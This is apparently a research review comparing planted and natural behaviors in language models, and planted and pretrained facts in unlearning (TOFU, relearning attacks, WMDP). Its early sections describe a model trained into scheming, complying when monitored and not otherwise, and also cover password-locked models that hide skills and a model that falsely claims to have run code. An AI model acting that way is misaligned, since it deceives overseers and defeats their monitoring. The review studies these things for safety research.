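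Models with planted behaviors can differ greatly from the original model. Wang and colleagues tested 80 models from Pando, an earlier suite in which each model follows a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. On average, the released versions kept 85.7 percent of the original model's score for chat quality but only 46.7 percent of its score for the naturalness of written reasoning. Retraining on preference pairs recovered much of the loss.

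Their recommendations are to use preference training over ordinary fine-tuning on examples, not to add chat data automatically, and to blend the finished model with the original:

W = (1 − q) · W₀ + q · W₁

W₀ is the original weights, W₁ is the weights after planting, and q is a number between 0 and 1. A lower q gives a more natural model with a weaker planted behavior. The advice about chat data conflicts with the earlier advice to mix in as much unrelated data as possible. Mixing can dilute the traces in a model's activations, but Wang and colleagues found that some of the *Lottery* models trained on mixed data had lost chat quality and natural reasoning.

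Wang and colleagues also found that better-preserved models were easier to read with the logit lens. Across 19 of the *Lottery* models, success with the lens correlated at 0.76 with performance on a general-knowledge test. This complicates the idea that realistic models are always harder to audit. A model can come from an artificial process and still be well preserved, or the reverse, and these two kinds of realism may affect a tool differently. They suggest that the correlation may have implications for interpretability results. It does not establish that repairing a damaged model makes its behavior easier to find, since retraining changes several things at once.

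### Letting the behavior develop in training

Researchers can also plant only the ingredients of a behavior and see whether further training produces it. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) did this for scheming, where a model behaves as its developers want while it believes they are watching and pursues its own goals when it believes they are not. They trained Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, to maximize its help to all users over time, treat rules as means to an end, act on realistic estimates of risk and know how oversight works. None of this training included examples of the model behaving differently when unobserved.

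The model was then trained with reinforcement learning in three simulated jobs whose rules limited how helpful it could be. In one, a sales agent had to recommend an expensive plan to customers who needed only the free one. The reward depended on the quality of the work and on following the rule. Every training episode was monitored, so a model that complied only when watched received the same reward as one that always complied.

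Hadida and colleagues measured the "oversight flip", the rate of compliance when monitored minus the rate when unmonitored. Reinforcement learning raised its average in the three jobs from between 1 and 18 percentage points to between 43 and 95, even though the reward never favored this behavior.

But the behavior was still partly planted. After the same reinforcement learning, a control model without the implanted traits showed no such gap in two of the jobs. It showed some gap in the third, but this came from following the policy, not from reasoning about oversight. Hadida and colleagues conclude that the earlier training was responsible, not reinforcement learning alone. They had also worded the tasks to bring out as much of this reasoning as possible at the start. The result held fully on one other model and partly on another, but not on Nvidia's Nemotron models. The experiment is a more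 believable account of how such behavior could grow than a sleeper agent is, because nobody demonstrated the final behavior to the model. But it is not evidence that ordinary training would produce the traits in the first place.

### Known answers and shallow roots

Planting a behavior, like planting a secret word, gives researchers a known answer to score against. It also let Szablewski and colleagues keep the behavior the same while they changed how a model acquired it. Researchers have to discover a natural behavior before they can test on it, and a search that finds nothing may have missed one.

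Kane and colleagues, unusually, tried one method on both planted and natural behaviors. They train a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behavior, expecting a model that already has the tendency to learn it more readily. The method distinguished all seven of the AuditBench models that had passed their check from the unmodified Qwen3-14B. It also worked for two natural tendencies that other researchers had already found. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress in long conversations, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B tends to claim it has run code that it has not run. When they trained only 5 percent of the adjustable weights, Qwen reached 64 percent of the level that full training produced for false claims about code, and zero percent for two behaviors it was not known to have.

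This is encouraging for developing tools on planted models. But the natural and planted behaviors were different and appeared in different models, so the results do not show whether natural ones are harder to detect. The method also needs examples of the behavior the auditor suspects, and Kane and colleagues did not establish how often it gives false alarms or misses a behavior.

Redwood Research suspects that planted misbehavior is "shallow" compared with real scheming, because probes detect it easily and a little training can remove it. Greenblatt and colleagues raised related doubts about their own password-locked models. A model can implement a password check as one simple condition, whereas a natural tendency to hide a skill might depend on context in far more complicated ways. They had also trained the hidden skill specifically, which may have made it unusually easy to elicit.

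For these reasons, a tool's success at removing or detecting planted behaviors is weak evidence that it will work on natural ones, especially if every test model was trained the same way. Failure is stronger evidence, provided someone has checked that the model has the behavior. Redwood Research suggests instead studying habits that models acquired deeply in normal training, such as refusing harmful requests or exploiting flaws in how their work is scored. Researchers could then measure how hard these habits are to train away. The habits need not be harmful to be useful for this, but the experimenter can't control how the model acquired them.

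Greenblatt and colleagues ran the most direct test of shallowness so far, though a small one. They kept the hidden skill the same and changed only when the model learned to hide it. They used transformers of 18 million parameters that apply sequences of simple functions to digits. Some learned the full task first and were later fine-tuned to lock it behind a password, while others trained with the lock from the start. The second group needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent, but still unlocked after a fairly small number of demonstrations. More fine-tuning on the lock also made it harder to undo.

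## Are invented facts easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining?

In the small models that Greenblatt and colleagues trained, a lock on a skill was easier to undo when they added it late in training. Facts added late may also be easier to remove. Much unlearning research uses facts that the experimenters taught the model shortly before trying to remove them. If these facts are easier to remove than those learned in pretraining, the experiments make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

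### Forgetting invented authors

The best-known set of invented facts is TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning). *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models, and researchers still use it, as in *Forget What Comes Next* (2026). Maini and colleagues built it to imitate a private person who appears in one Wikipedia article and wants a model to forget them. They teach a model facts about 200 invented authors and then try to make it forget up to 20 of them.

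The facts had to be new to the model. In a trial run with 50 invented authors, GPT-4 gave most of them birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers". A model might guess facts that follow such patterns without having learned them. Maini and colleagues therefore chose details such as each author's birthplace, birth year and genre in advance, and took words for the book titles from a database of real books. On a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap with the correct answers, Llama-2-7B's answers scored 0.36 before fine-tuning and 0.98 afterward.

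Maini and colleagues judge forgetting by comparing the treated model with one fine-tuned on the remaining authors alone. For each question about a forgotten author, they compute a truth ratio:

R = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/n) / P(reworded correct answer)^(1/n)

P is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and n is the answer's length in tokens. The exponent keeps long answers from looking unlikely just because they are long. The average covers five wrong answers. If the model knows the fact, the ratio is low, even when it no longer repeats the answer word for word. A statistical test then estimates the probability (the p-value) that two models with the same underlying distribution of ratios would differ this much. If the p-value is below 0.05, Maini and colleagues treat the models as distinguishable and the forgetting as incomplete.

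By this standard, invented facts were hard to remove. Maini and colleagues tried four methods, including gradient ascent and gradient difference. On the smallest task, forgetting two authors, no method reached 0.05, and training for twice as long did not help. On the larger tasks some runs reached 0.05, but those models had become unusable. A model that produces gibberish can pass the test because it assigns similarly low probabilities to right and wrong answers, so they score a model's usefulness separately.

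Newer methods do much better on the same task. In *BLADE* (2026), a language model judge gave the paper's own method a combined score of 0.97 out of 1 for forgetting two authors, compared with 0.49 for gradient difference. However, both BLADE and the runner-up, PDU, did worse when the treated models were fine-tuned once more on the forget set. That attack can also reteach the facts, so it doesn't show that they had survived in the weights.

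TOFU cannot show whether invented facts are easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining, because it tests the removal of invented facts only. Maini and colleagues list the reliance on fine-tuned facts among the benchmark's limitations.

### One test for both kinds of fact

Deeb and Roger made the comparison that TOFU lacks. They ran the same relearning test on four datasets, three learned in pretraining and one learned in fine-tuning. They mainly used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta.

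| Dataset | Facts to remove | When learned | Retain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major events in the twentieth century | Pretraining | Educational web text |
| MMLU | Exam questions from many subjects | Pretraining | Exam questions from other subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 questions on biology and cybersecurity | Pretraining | Educational web text |
| Random Birthdays | Birth years of invented people | Fine-tuning | Exam questions |

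To keep the facts independent, Deeb and Roger sorted the subjects of MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, into ten categories with little overlap. The attacker trained on four categories, one was used for testing, and the other five served as retain data. Some WMDP questions repeat each other or test a skill instead of a fact, so Deeb and Roger filtered them out. The filter cut the set from 3,260 questions to 785 and also removed many suitable ones.

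They then applied three unlearning methods to each dataset: gradient difference, RMU and Random Incorrect Answer, which trains the model on false statements. For example, one of the Years questions asks when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. The correct answer is 1975, so the method trains the model on sentences that give each of the three wrong options, 1971, 1973 and 1978.

The unlearning used ordinary sentences, while the attack and the final measurement used multiple-choice questions, so a method had to suppress the fact itself rather than one way of asking about it. The attacker fine-tuned the treated model on four fifths of the facts, and Deeb and Roger measured accuracy on the remaining fifth. They tried six learning rates, which set how large each adjustment to the weights is, and reported the attack's best result, which slightly favors the attacker. In the main comparison, they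 kept to their 5 percent limit on the drop in retained accuracy.

The recovery rate divides the treated model's accuracy after this retraining by the untreated model's. In a made-up example, an untreated model answers 70 percent of the held-out questions correctly after retraining. Unlearning reduces a copy of it to 30 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so the copy appears to have forgotten almost everything. Retraining on the other facts then brings the copy to 63 percent. The recovery rate is 63/70, or 90 percent, so most of the knowledge was still there. If retraining had brought the copy only to 35 percent, the rate would be 50 percent, but this would not mean that half the knowledge had survived, because guessing alone gives 25/70, or about 36 percent.

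### What came back

On all three pretrained datasets, every method had a recovery rate above 88 percent. Deeb and Roger also recovered most of the lost accuracy in a model that Li and colleagues had treated with RMU and released.

The birthdays gave a very different result. With gradient difference and Random Incorrect Answer, the recovery rate was below 35 percent. An untreated model gets nearly all the birthdays right, so accuracy after the attack was also below about 35 percent, close to the 31.2 percent achieved by a model that had never seen the birthdays. This test suggests that the two methods removed nearly all of what the model had learned.

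RMU was the exception. The recovery rate for the birthdays stayed high after RMU, so not every method removes planted facts. The birthdays may have remained recoverable because RMU does not directly train the model away from particular answers.

Sampling error is too small to explain the difference. Each accuracy comes from two held-out sets of 157 questions, which gives a margin of at most about 5.5 percentage points. But that margin covers only the choice of questions. The comparison uses one dataset of planted facts, so it can't show how much the result would vary with others, such as TOFU's biographies.

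### Whether protecting other abilities gets in the way

An unlearning method has to leave the rest of the model working, which might prevent it from removing facts thoroughly. Deeb and Roger tested this using RMU on the Years dataset, lowering the retain weight step by step to zero to make the unlearning stronger. Even when accuracy on retained material had dropped to 25 percent, the level of guessing, the attack still recovered much of the targeted information. Retraining often recovered the facts with no retain term as well. These methods can therefore severely damage a model's general performance and still leave the unwanted facts in its weights.

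*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives the opposite explanation, that Deeb and Roger allowed too much damage. It reports 50 unlearning runs on WMDP, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. What the model forgot before a run began to disrupt other material stayed forgotten after the attack, but later forgetting was usually reversible. Robustness could collapse after a disruption of only 0.1 percent, whereas Deeb and Roger permitted 5 percent.

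The two findings are compatible, because Deeb and Roger report results for limits of 5, 10, 30 and 100 percent but none below 5 percent, and a tighter limit might have made the methods look better on pretrained facts. The limit alone seems less likely to explain the birthday results, since two of the methods succeeded on birthdays under the same 5 percent limit. Planted facts might take less disruption to remove, but the experiment did not measure this.

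Pretrained facts can also be made much harder to recover. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies Deeb and Roger's test to newer methods. With a version of RMU that adds two techniques, accuracy on Years was 31.7 percent before the attack and 33.7 percent after it. A version with only one of those techniques did worse on cybersecurity questions, where accuracy rose from 28.0 to 50.5 percent. The 88 percent figure describes three methods available in 2024 and does not show the limit of what unlearning can do to pretrained knowledge.

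### Could the test have missed the birthdays?

A low recovery rate could mean that the birthdays were gone, or that they were still in the weights and retraining failed to bring them out. Deeb and Roger tested the second possibility with a model that they knew still contained the birthdays.

The researchers froze the upper half of the network's layers and trained the model on the birthdays until it got 98 percent right, so the information had to be in the lower half. They then froze the lower half and applied gradient difference to the upper half. This could stop the model from giving the answers but could not change the layers that contained them.

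They also tried to make the hiding as selective as possible. The retain data were other invented birthdays, so the model had to suppress some people's birth years while still giving others, and could not succeed by refusing all birthday questions. After unlearning, the model scored 35 percent on the birthdays it was meant to forget and 82 percent on the ones it was meant to keep.

Retraining quickly raised the rate from 35 percent to 83 percent, about the same as for the birthdays the model was meant to keep. The test can therefore uncover hidden birthdays, even those hidden person by person. This makes the low rates in the main experiment more convincing, because the control used the same type of fact and one of the same methods. However, the control used different retain data and applied the loss only to the numbers in each text.

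The control still doesn't prove that the facts were removed, because its suppression was deliberately confined to the upper layers. When gradient difference can change the whole network, it might hide facts in ways that retraining does not undo. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this, and are also unsure how well the control represents knowledge that a model hides without this restriction.

### The duplicate names

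The first version of the paper reported no such difference between the datasets. It gave a minimum recovery rate of 88 percent for every method tested, including on the birthdays. Nobody had noticed that the random name generator had produced a few names more than once, each time with a different birth year.

A reviewer for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, asked about duplicate names. Deeb and Roger found the mistake, replaced the duplicates with new people and reran the experiment. Retraining could no longer recover most of the birthdays after unlearning with gradient difference or Random Incorrect Answer. They published the correction and explained the error. Their results for the three pretrained datasets did not change.

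The correction reversed the paper's finding on planted facts. The faulty birthday data had seemed to confirm that unlearning fails on every kind of fact, but the corrected results are evidence that a common kind of test is too easy. Deeb and Roger now recommend testing on pretrained information, because their birthday results overestimate how robust some methods are.

It is a little worrying that a few repeated names could have such a large effect. The note does not explain how they made the other birthdays recoverable, and until someone does, it is reasonable to suspect that the result for planted facts depends on unexamined details of the dataset.

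### A later rerun

In *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran the same type of attack on the same four datasets, using an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and another open model, Zephyr 7B. For gradient difference, they found a narrower gap in the same direction.

| Accuracy with gradient difference, percent (Guo, Wen and colleagues) | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After retraining |
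|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: Random Birthdays | 99.3 | 64.9 | 80.2 |
| Llama: Years | 63.2 | 25.9 | 68.3 |
| Llama: WMDP-Deduped | 65.6 | 30.5 | 62.4 |
| Llama: MMLU | 54.7 | 35.0 | 57.6 |
| Zephyr: Random Birthdays | 96.1 | 32.5 | 46.5 |
| Zephyr: Years | 56.3 | 26.0 | 58.9 |
| Zephyr: WMDP-Deduped | 59.2 | 26.8 | 52.2 |
| Zephyr: MMLU | 54.7 | 34.4 | 48.4 |

On the pretrained datasets, accuracy after the attack was at least 88 percent of its original level for both models. On the birthdays, it was 48 percent for Zephyr and 81 percent for Llama. These shares are not quite recovery rates, because the original accuracies were measured before any retraining. Random Incorrect Answer gave similar shares on the birthdays, with 49 percent for Zephyr and 74 percent for Llama.

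The Llama figure is less of a contradiction than it looks, because gradient difference had reduced that model's accuracy on the birthdays only to 64.9 percent. Most of the 80.2 percent after the attack was therefore knowledge the model had shown all along. Guo, Wen and colleagues list one group of settings for each method, and these may have been too weak for facts the model knew so well. They also do not state whether they used the corrected birthdays. Their rerun supports the claim that planted facts come back less, but it gives no reason to expect a gap as wide as the one Deeb and Roger found.

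The gap also depends on the method. Guo, Wen and colleagues propose one that puts selected groups of layers back into the original model and performs the unlearning there, so that changes in other layers cannot hide the facts. After this unlearning and the attack, Llama scored 43.9 percent on the birthdays, 38.8 percent on WMDP-Deduped, 36.0 percent on Years and 28.0 percent on MMLU. By this measure, the planted facts were no longer closest to chance. A method that works well on pretrained facts may therefore show little or none of the gap that made the birthdays a misleading test of older methods.

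### Why planted facts might come out more easily

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes to a model, which later training can easily reverse. Chew and colleagues report results consistent with this in models that also read images. Under identical settings, performance on planted knowledge dropped sharply during the first pass through the forget set, while performance on pretrained knowledge fell much more slowly. These results show how quickly performance falls but not whether the knowledge can return, so they support only part of the explanation.

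The random pairing of names and years might matter instead. Nothing else the model knows helps it remember that an invented person was born in 1965, so it has to memorize each birthday separately. Such isolated facts might be easier to erase, and retraining on some of them might do little to bring back the rest. But the exact years of historical events are also fairly independent of one another, and they came back about as well as the other pretrained facts. If isolation were the main cause, recovery on Years should fall between recovery on the birthdays and recovery on the exam questions.

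Deeb and Roger's experiment cannot show whether invented facts are easier to remove, because the birthdays differ from the other datasets both in being invented and in being learned last. To separate these effects, an experiment would need true facts that a model learns only in fine-tuning, or invented facts that it learns in pretraining.

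## Does it matter that the facts are invented, or only when they were learned?

A reader of Roger's post about the paper, titled *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, asked whether the birthdays were easy to unlearn because they were made up or because the model had learned them last, in fine-tuning, and whether they would be harder to unlearn if they had appeared throughout the pretraining corpus. One reply suggested that both causes probably played a part. A later reply leaned toward fine-tuning, because there was by then stronger evidence that its effects are shallow and easy to undo.

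A fact can be real or invented, and a model can learn it in pretraining or in fine-tuning. Most experiments use only two of these four combinations, real facts from pretraining and invented facts from fine-tuning. For real facts from fine-tuning, the closest work is by Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Unlearning*, who fine-tuned a model on facts it already knew. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, put invented biographies into the pretraining data.

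| | Learned in pretraining | Learned in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Real facts | Years, MMLU and WMDP (Deeb and Roger) | Approximated by teaching known facts again (Borisiuk and colleagues) |
| Invented facts | Inserted biographies (Wei and colleagues) | TOFU (Maini and colleagues), Random Birthdays (Deeb and Roger) |

No published study seems to have run all four with the same unlearning method and the same relearning test.

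### Comparisons that change both at once

Chew and colleagues made their matched pairs of real and invented subjects for GEMMU, a benchmark for unlearning in models that handle both images and text. Each invented set has 40 subjects. The people have pictures and biographies, and the landmarks have generated images and details such as a location and completion date. The team taught the invented subjects to two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B.

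The sharp early drop in planted knowledge appeared in both models under Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), a variant of gradient ascent that pushes less hard as the unwanted answers become unlikely. The gap was smaller when averaged over eight methods, because some methods caused almost no forgetting and others made the model collapse entirely.

Both the planting and the unlearning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Both changes were therefore restricted in the same way, which may have made the unlearning easier. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that full fine-tuning could behave differently.

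An earlier study, *PULSE* (Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues, 2025), found a much larger difference in damage. Kawakami and colleagues taught LLaVA-1.5-13B about 100 fictional people and unlearned 50 of them. In a separate experiment, they unlearned 20 celebrities whom the original model already knew well. Accuracy on the targets fell in both cases. But unlearning the fictional people lowered the model's score on a general test of image understanding by at most about 10 percent, while unlearning the celebrities lowered it by over 90 percent. The experiments also differed in the number of people, and Kawakami and colleagues mention LoRA only for the fictional ones. If they adjusted all the weights to remove the celebrities, that could explain some of the extra damage.

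In both studies the real subjects are also the pretrained ones, so neither answers the reader's question.

### A proof about the cost of forgetting

Chew and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the difference. Let T(θ) measure how well a model with weights θ knows the target, and H(θ) how well it knows other concepts. Forgetting succeeds when T falls to or below a threshold τ. The resulting loss of knowledge about other concepts is H(θ₀) − H(θᵤ), where θ₀ and θᵤ are the pretrained model's weights before and after unlearning.

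The first half of their proposition concerns planted knowledge, which the original model did not have, so T(θ₀) is already at or below τ. Restoring the weights to θ₀ removes the target, and the difference in H from the original model is H(θ₀) − H(θ₀), which is zero.

The second half concerns knowledge that θ₀ already has. The score must then fall by at least γ = T(θ₀) − τ, and under three assumptions

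H(θ₀) − H(θᵤ) ≥ μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K > 0

The assumptions supply the three constants:

- The target score changes by at most K for each unit of distance that the weights move. Forgetting therefore requires a move of at least γ/K.
- The original model is already close to its best on the other concepts. To a first approximation, a small move can improve H by at most ε₀ per unit of distance.
- Moving a distance d in any direction leaves H at least μd²/2 below what that first approximation predicts. This stands for the idea that the target is entangled with everything else.

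A move of length d then has a net penalty of at least μd²/2 − ε₀d. The penalty grows with the square of the distance and the possible gain only in proportion to it, so the penalty outweighs the gain for any long enough move. The further condition ε₀ < μγ/(2K) ensures that the shortest move that achieves forgetting is long enough. With made-up values of γ = 1, K = 2, μ = 0.8 and ε₀ = 0.1, the weights must move at least 0.5. At that distance the penalty is at least 0.1 and the gain at most 0.05, so forgetting has a net penalty of at least 0.05.

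Most of the conclusion comes from the third assumption, that every possible change to the weights does harm. Chew and colleagues themselves call this assumption strong. By contrast, *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) bases its theory on models whose weights can move in many directions with almost no effect on predictions. The bound fails if any direction lowers the target score without affecting the other concepts. The proof assumes that pretrained knowledge is thoroughly entangled and doesn't show that it is.

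The first half needs no such assumptions, but it only establishes that a solution without collateral loss exists. An unlearning method starts from the fine-tuned weights and usually has no record of the earlier ones. Gradient ascent on the forget-set loss is not guaranteed to lead back to them. Every TOFU model has such earlier weights, yet the methods that Maini and colleagues tried failed to forget the invented authors cleanly. Returning to the earlier weights would also erase the authors that the model is supposed to keep, a loss that the proposition does not count because θ₀ contains no knowledge of them.

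The way back also doesn't depend on the fact being invented. It would exist equally for a true fact that the model first learned in fine-tuning. If the proposition explains anything about planted facts, the explanation lies in when the model learned them.

*Revisiting the Past* (2025) builds its unlearning update from saved copies of the model's earlier weights. In one test, the model was trained on the forget data twice, with two passes over ordinary web text in between. Copies from before the first exposure still gave results close to the ideal model, while copies from after it worked less well. For a well-known fact that recurs throughout a pretraining corpus, there may be no useful copy from before the model was first trained on it.

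### Real facts, taught twice

Borisiuk and colleagues use real facts and vary the training stage. Their benchmark, DUAL (DUET in an earlier version), has about 28,600 questions and answers from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They started with 57,000 facts and kept those that Llama 3.1 8B already got roughly right. They compare the released model with a version fine-tuned on the whole benchmark using LoRA.

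They then made the model unlearn facts about either the 5 percent of cities with the most Wikipedia links or the 5 percent with the fewest. The scores below measure how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones, from 0 to 1.

| Overlap with correct answers (Borisiuk and colleagues) | Before | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare facts to forget, released model | 0.691 | 0.476 | 0.465 | 0.450 |
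| Rare facts to forget, fine-tuned model | 0.987 | 0.350 | 0.756 | 0.428 |
| Popular facts to forget, released model | 0.766 | 0.918 | 0.908 | 0.922 |
| Popular facts to forget, fine-tuned model | 0.935 | 0.206 | 0.220 | 0.364 |
| Facts to keep after unlearning rare ones, released model | 0.871 | 0.717 | 0.779 | 0.790 |
| Facts to keep after unlearning rare ones, fine-tuned model | 0.990 | 0.931 | 0.987 | 0.944 |
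| Facts to keep after unlearning popular ones, released model | 0.871 | 0.864 | 0.884 | 0.888 |
| Facts to keep after unlearning popular ones, fine-tuned model | 0.990 | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.849 |

Surprisingly, the released model got better at the popular facts it was supposed to forget. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that the unlearning acted as further training on familiar material. That is hard to reconcile with gradient ascent, which makes the correct answers less likely. The overlap score also depends on matching wording, so a change in the model's phrasing might explain part of the improvement.

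The fine-tuned model forgot the popular facts, but it lost more of the facts it was meant to keep. With rare facts, it kept more than the released model under every method. Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on the facts first makes unlearning smoother and easier to tune. They found similar patterns in Gemma 7B.

These results suggest that the training stage matters even when every fact is real. They don't isolate its effect, because the fine-tuned model had learned each fact twice, in pretraining and again in fine-tuning. Its fine-tuning also included the facts it was meant to keep, which could explain some of its better retention.

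The scores suggest that unlearning does more than reverse the most recent stage of training. If that were all it did, the fine-tuned model should have fallen back to about the released model's starting score, which was 0.766 for popular facts. It fell to between 0.206 and 0.364. But there was no relearning test, so the facts from pretraining may have remained in the weights while the model stopped giving them.

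### The same data at different points in fine-tuning

Yu and colleagues tested whether the most recently learned material is the easiest to remove, as it should be if planted facts are easy to remove because they are recent. They found close to the opposite. They fine-tuned five models, from 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four datasets: general instructions, facts about TOFU's invented authors, math problems and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last, while the other three datasets stayed in the same order. They then unlearned the refusals using gradient ascent, NPO and a simplified version of NPO.

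In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the model had learned the refusals last. With gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, the average log probability of the refusals fell by 14.9 when the model had learned them first, 7.2 when second, 8.2 when third, and 2.9 when last. Side effects also varied with the order, and in some models the change in math accuracy after unlearning differed by more than 20 percentage points.

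*Revisiting the Past* cites this result as showing that targets introduced late are the most challenging kind. Deeb and Roger concluded nearly the opposite from their experiments with birthdays, that benchmarks are too easy when they plant facts at the end. Both findings can be true because Yu and colleagues measured how quickly refusals became unlikely, while Deeb and Roger measured whether facts came back after retraining. All four positions also lie within fine-tuning, so a model could lose older planted material faster than fresh planted material and still retain pretrained knowledge longer than either. Refusing is also a tendency rather than a fact, so results for refusals may not apply to birthdays.

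The order of training also affected how deeply the model forgot. In a smaller experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, Yu and colleagues taught the model two differently worded unsafe answers and a refusal for each of 40 prompts, in six different orders, and then applied unlearning to one of the unsafe answers. Only that wording became less likely after four of the orders, but both wordings became less likely after the other two.

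Their theorem explains why order can matter at all. It covers linear regression with more parameters than data, trained in two stages. Suppose two models see the same datasets in opposite orders and end up with slightly different weights. Gradient ascent on the same forget set multiplies part of that difference at every step, so that after enough steps t the gap between their predictions satisfies

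gap ≥ c · (1 + ρ)²ᵗ

where c and ρ are positive constants that depend on the data, the step size and the initial difference. A model retrained without the forget set gives a single set of predictions, and two models that keep drifting apart cannot both match it. The classical standard of unlearning is therefore out of reach, in general, for a method that uses only the forget set and ignores the model's training history. The theorem does not cover methods that also train on retained data, such as gradient difference.

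### Different content, learned at the same time

Training adjusts the weights in the same way whether a sentence is true or false. Whether a fact is invented can therefore matter only indirectly, through how often the fact appears, how many wordings it has and what it is connected to. Two studies vary such properties without changing when the model learns the facts.

In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) mixed random ten-character strings and ordinary sentence pairs into the training data of a small translation model. Each set had 512 items, which the model saw once, 10 times or 100 times. The random strings took more steps of gradient ascent to unlearn, but removing them barely harmed translation. The ordinary sentences took fewer steps, but translation quality fell as they were unlearned. Content alone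 can therefore change both how quickly a model forgets and how much its other abilities suffer. An invented birthday lies between the two kinds of content, since it is an arbitrary pairing inside a normal sentence.

The second study is closer to TOFU. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, used only invented biographical facts, taught them all in fine-tuning, and varied only the text that presented them. Facts were harder to unlearn when the model had learned them in three wordings instead of one. Unlearning was easier when the retained facts had several wordings, and giving several wordings to both the retained facts and the facts to be unlearned helped overall. Facts were much harder to remove when they shared a paragraph with facts the model should keep. Removing them was easier if each fact had its own sentence, or if the whole paragraph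 was to be unlearned.

Well-known real facts appear in many wordings, usually in passages full of other information, and Random Birthdays has neither feature. Some of the apparent effect of invention or timing may therefore come from how experimenters write their datasets, which they could change without changing whether the facts are invented or when the model learns them. Wu and colleagues left the same test in pretraining to future work, citing the cost and the lack of public information about what existing models were trained on.

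### Invented facts in pretraining

Wei and colleagues used about 200,000 hours of processor time to train their Hubble models, which have 1 or 8 billion parameters and come in pairs. They trained one model in each pair on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with passages inserted. These included biographies of made-up people, each with nine details such as a nationality, a birthday and an identification number. Individual passages appeared between 1 and 256 times, and together the insertions made up at most 0.08 percent of the training tokens.

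The twin model that was never trained on the material serves as a reference. Wei and colleagues used it to score three methods, including RMU, on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. They tried to remove half of the biographies that had appeared 256 times and keep the other half.

None of the methods brought the first half down to the twin's level while leaving the other half intact. All of them damaged the biographies the model should have kept, even when they used those biographies as retain data. Invented facts are evidently not easy to remove selectively once a model has learned them in pretraining. But when a model learns about invented authors through fine-tuning, removing some of them also damages its knowledge of the others, so this result alone does not show that pretraining made the task harder.

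Timing within pretraining also mattered. In six more models with 1 billion parameters, Wei and colleagues inserted the passages only during certain phases of training. A model trained on them only in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end, so no unlearning was needed. Inserting them only in the last quarter led to more memorization than including them throughout. A pretrained fact that survives to the end is therefore likely to be one that kept appearing during training or appeared late, so "learned in pretraining" is a rather mixed category.

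Testing whether it matters when the facts were learned would require comparing two Hubble models, one that learned the biographies in pretraining and one that was pretrained without them and then fine-tuned on them until it knew them equally well. Both models would then need the same unlearning and relearning tests. Wei and colleagues report neither the fine-tuned model nor a relearning test.

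## How well does suppression of hazardous knowledge hold up?

Hazardous knowledge consists mostly of real facts that models learn in pretraining. Historical dates are facts of the same kind, and they came back after every unlearning method Deeb and Roger tried. Li and colleagues built WMDP to test whether a method can remove hazardous knowledge, and they did so without publishing the knowledge itself.

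### Questions close to the danger

Technical consultants and researchers from the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities helped build WMDP. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) reports that 1,273 of WMDP's 3,668 questions cover biosecurity, 1,987 cover cybersecurity and 408 cover chemical security.

To write the questions in WMDP, Li and colleagues started from threat models, which break an attack into stages, and asked what an attacker would need to know at each stage. Most of the questions cover offensive knowledge, because removing defensive knowledge such as biosafety rules would hurt legitimate users. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels: general science that a model should keep, expert knowledge close to the hazards, and the hazardous knowledge itself. They test only the middle level, hoping that a model without that expert knowledge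 will also lack most of the hazardous knowledge.

Li and colleagues checked WMDP as a proxy for hazardous knowledge using 122 biology questions that they had set aside as too sensitive to publish. Unlearning lowered a model's accuracy on these about as much as on the public questions. This supports the use of WMDP as a proxy, but both sets came from the same project and had the same format. The result is weaker evidence about whether a model could guide someone through a real attack. Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the necessary knowledge, but a high score does not make a model dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows.

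### What RMU achieved and what came back

RMU looked very successful at first. It reduced the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 63.7 to 31.2 percent and its cybersecurity score from 44.0 to 28.2 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent. Three earlier methods removed less hazardous knowledge and lowered MMLU scores by 7 to 17 points. But RMU also greatly lowered scores on the MMLU subjects closest to the targets, virology and computer security. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

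They also looked for hidden knowledge by training simple classifiers on the model's activations, but these did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for attack prompts failed after 2,500 steps, although it had succeeded in fewer than 50 against the untreated model. But they ran it on only one question from each of the two subjects. They left fine-tuning out of their threat model because a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning just before it offers the model to users.

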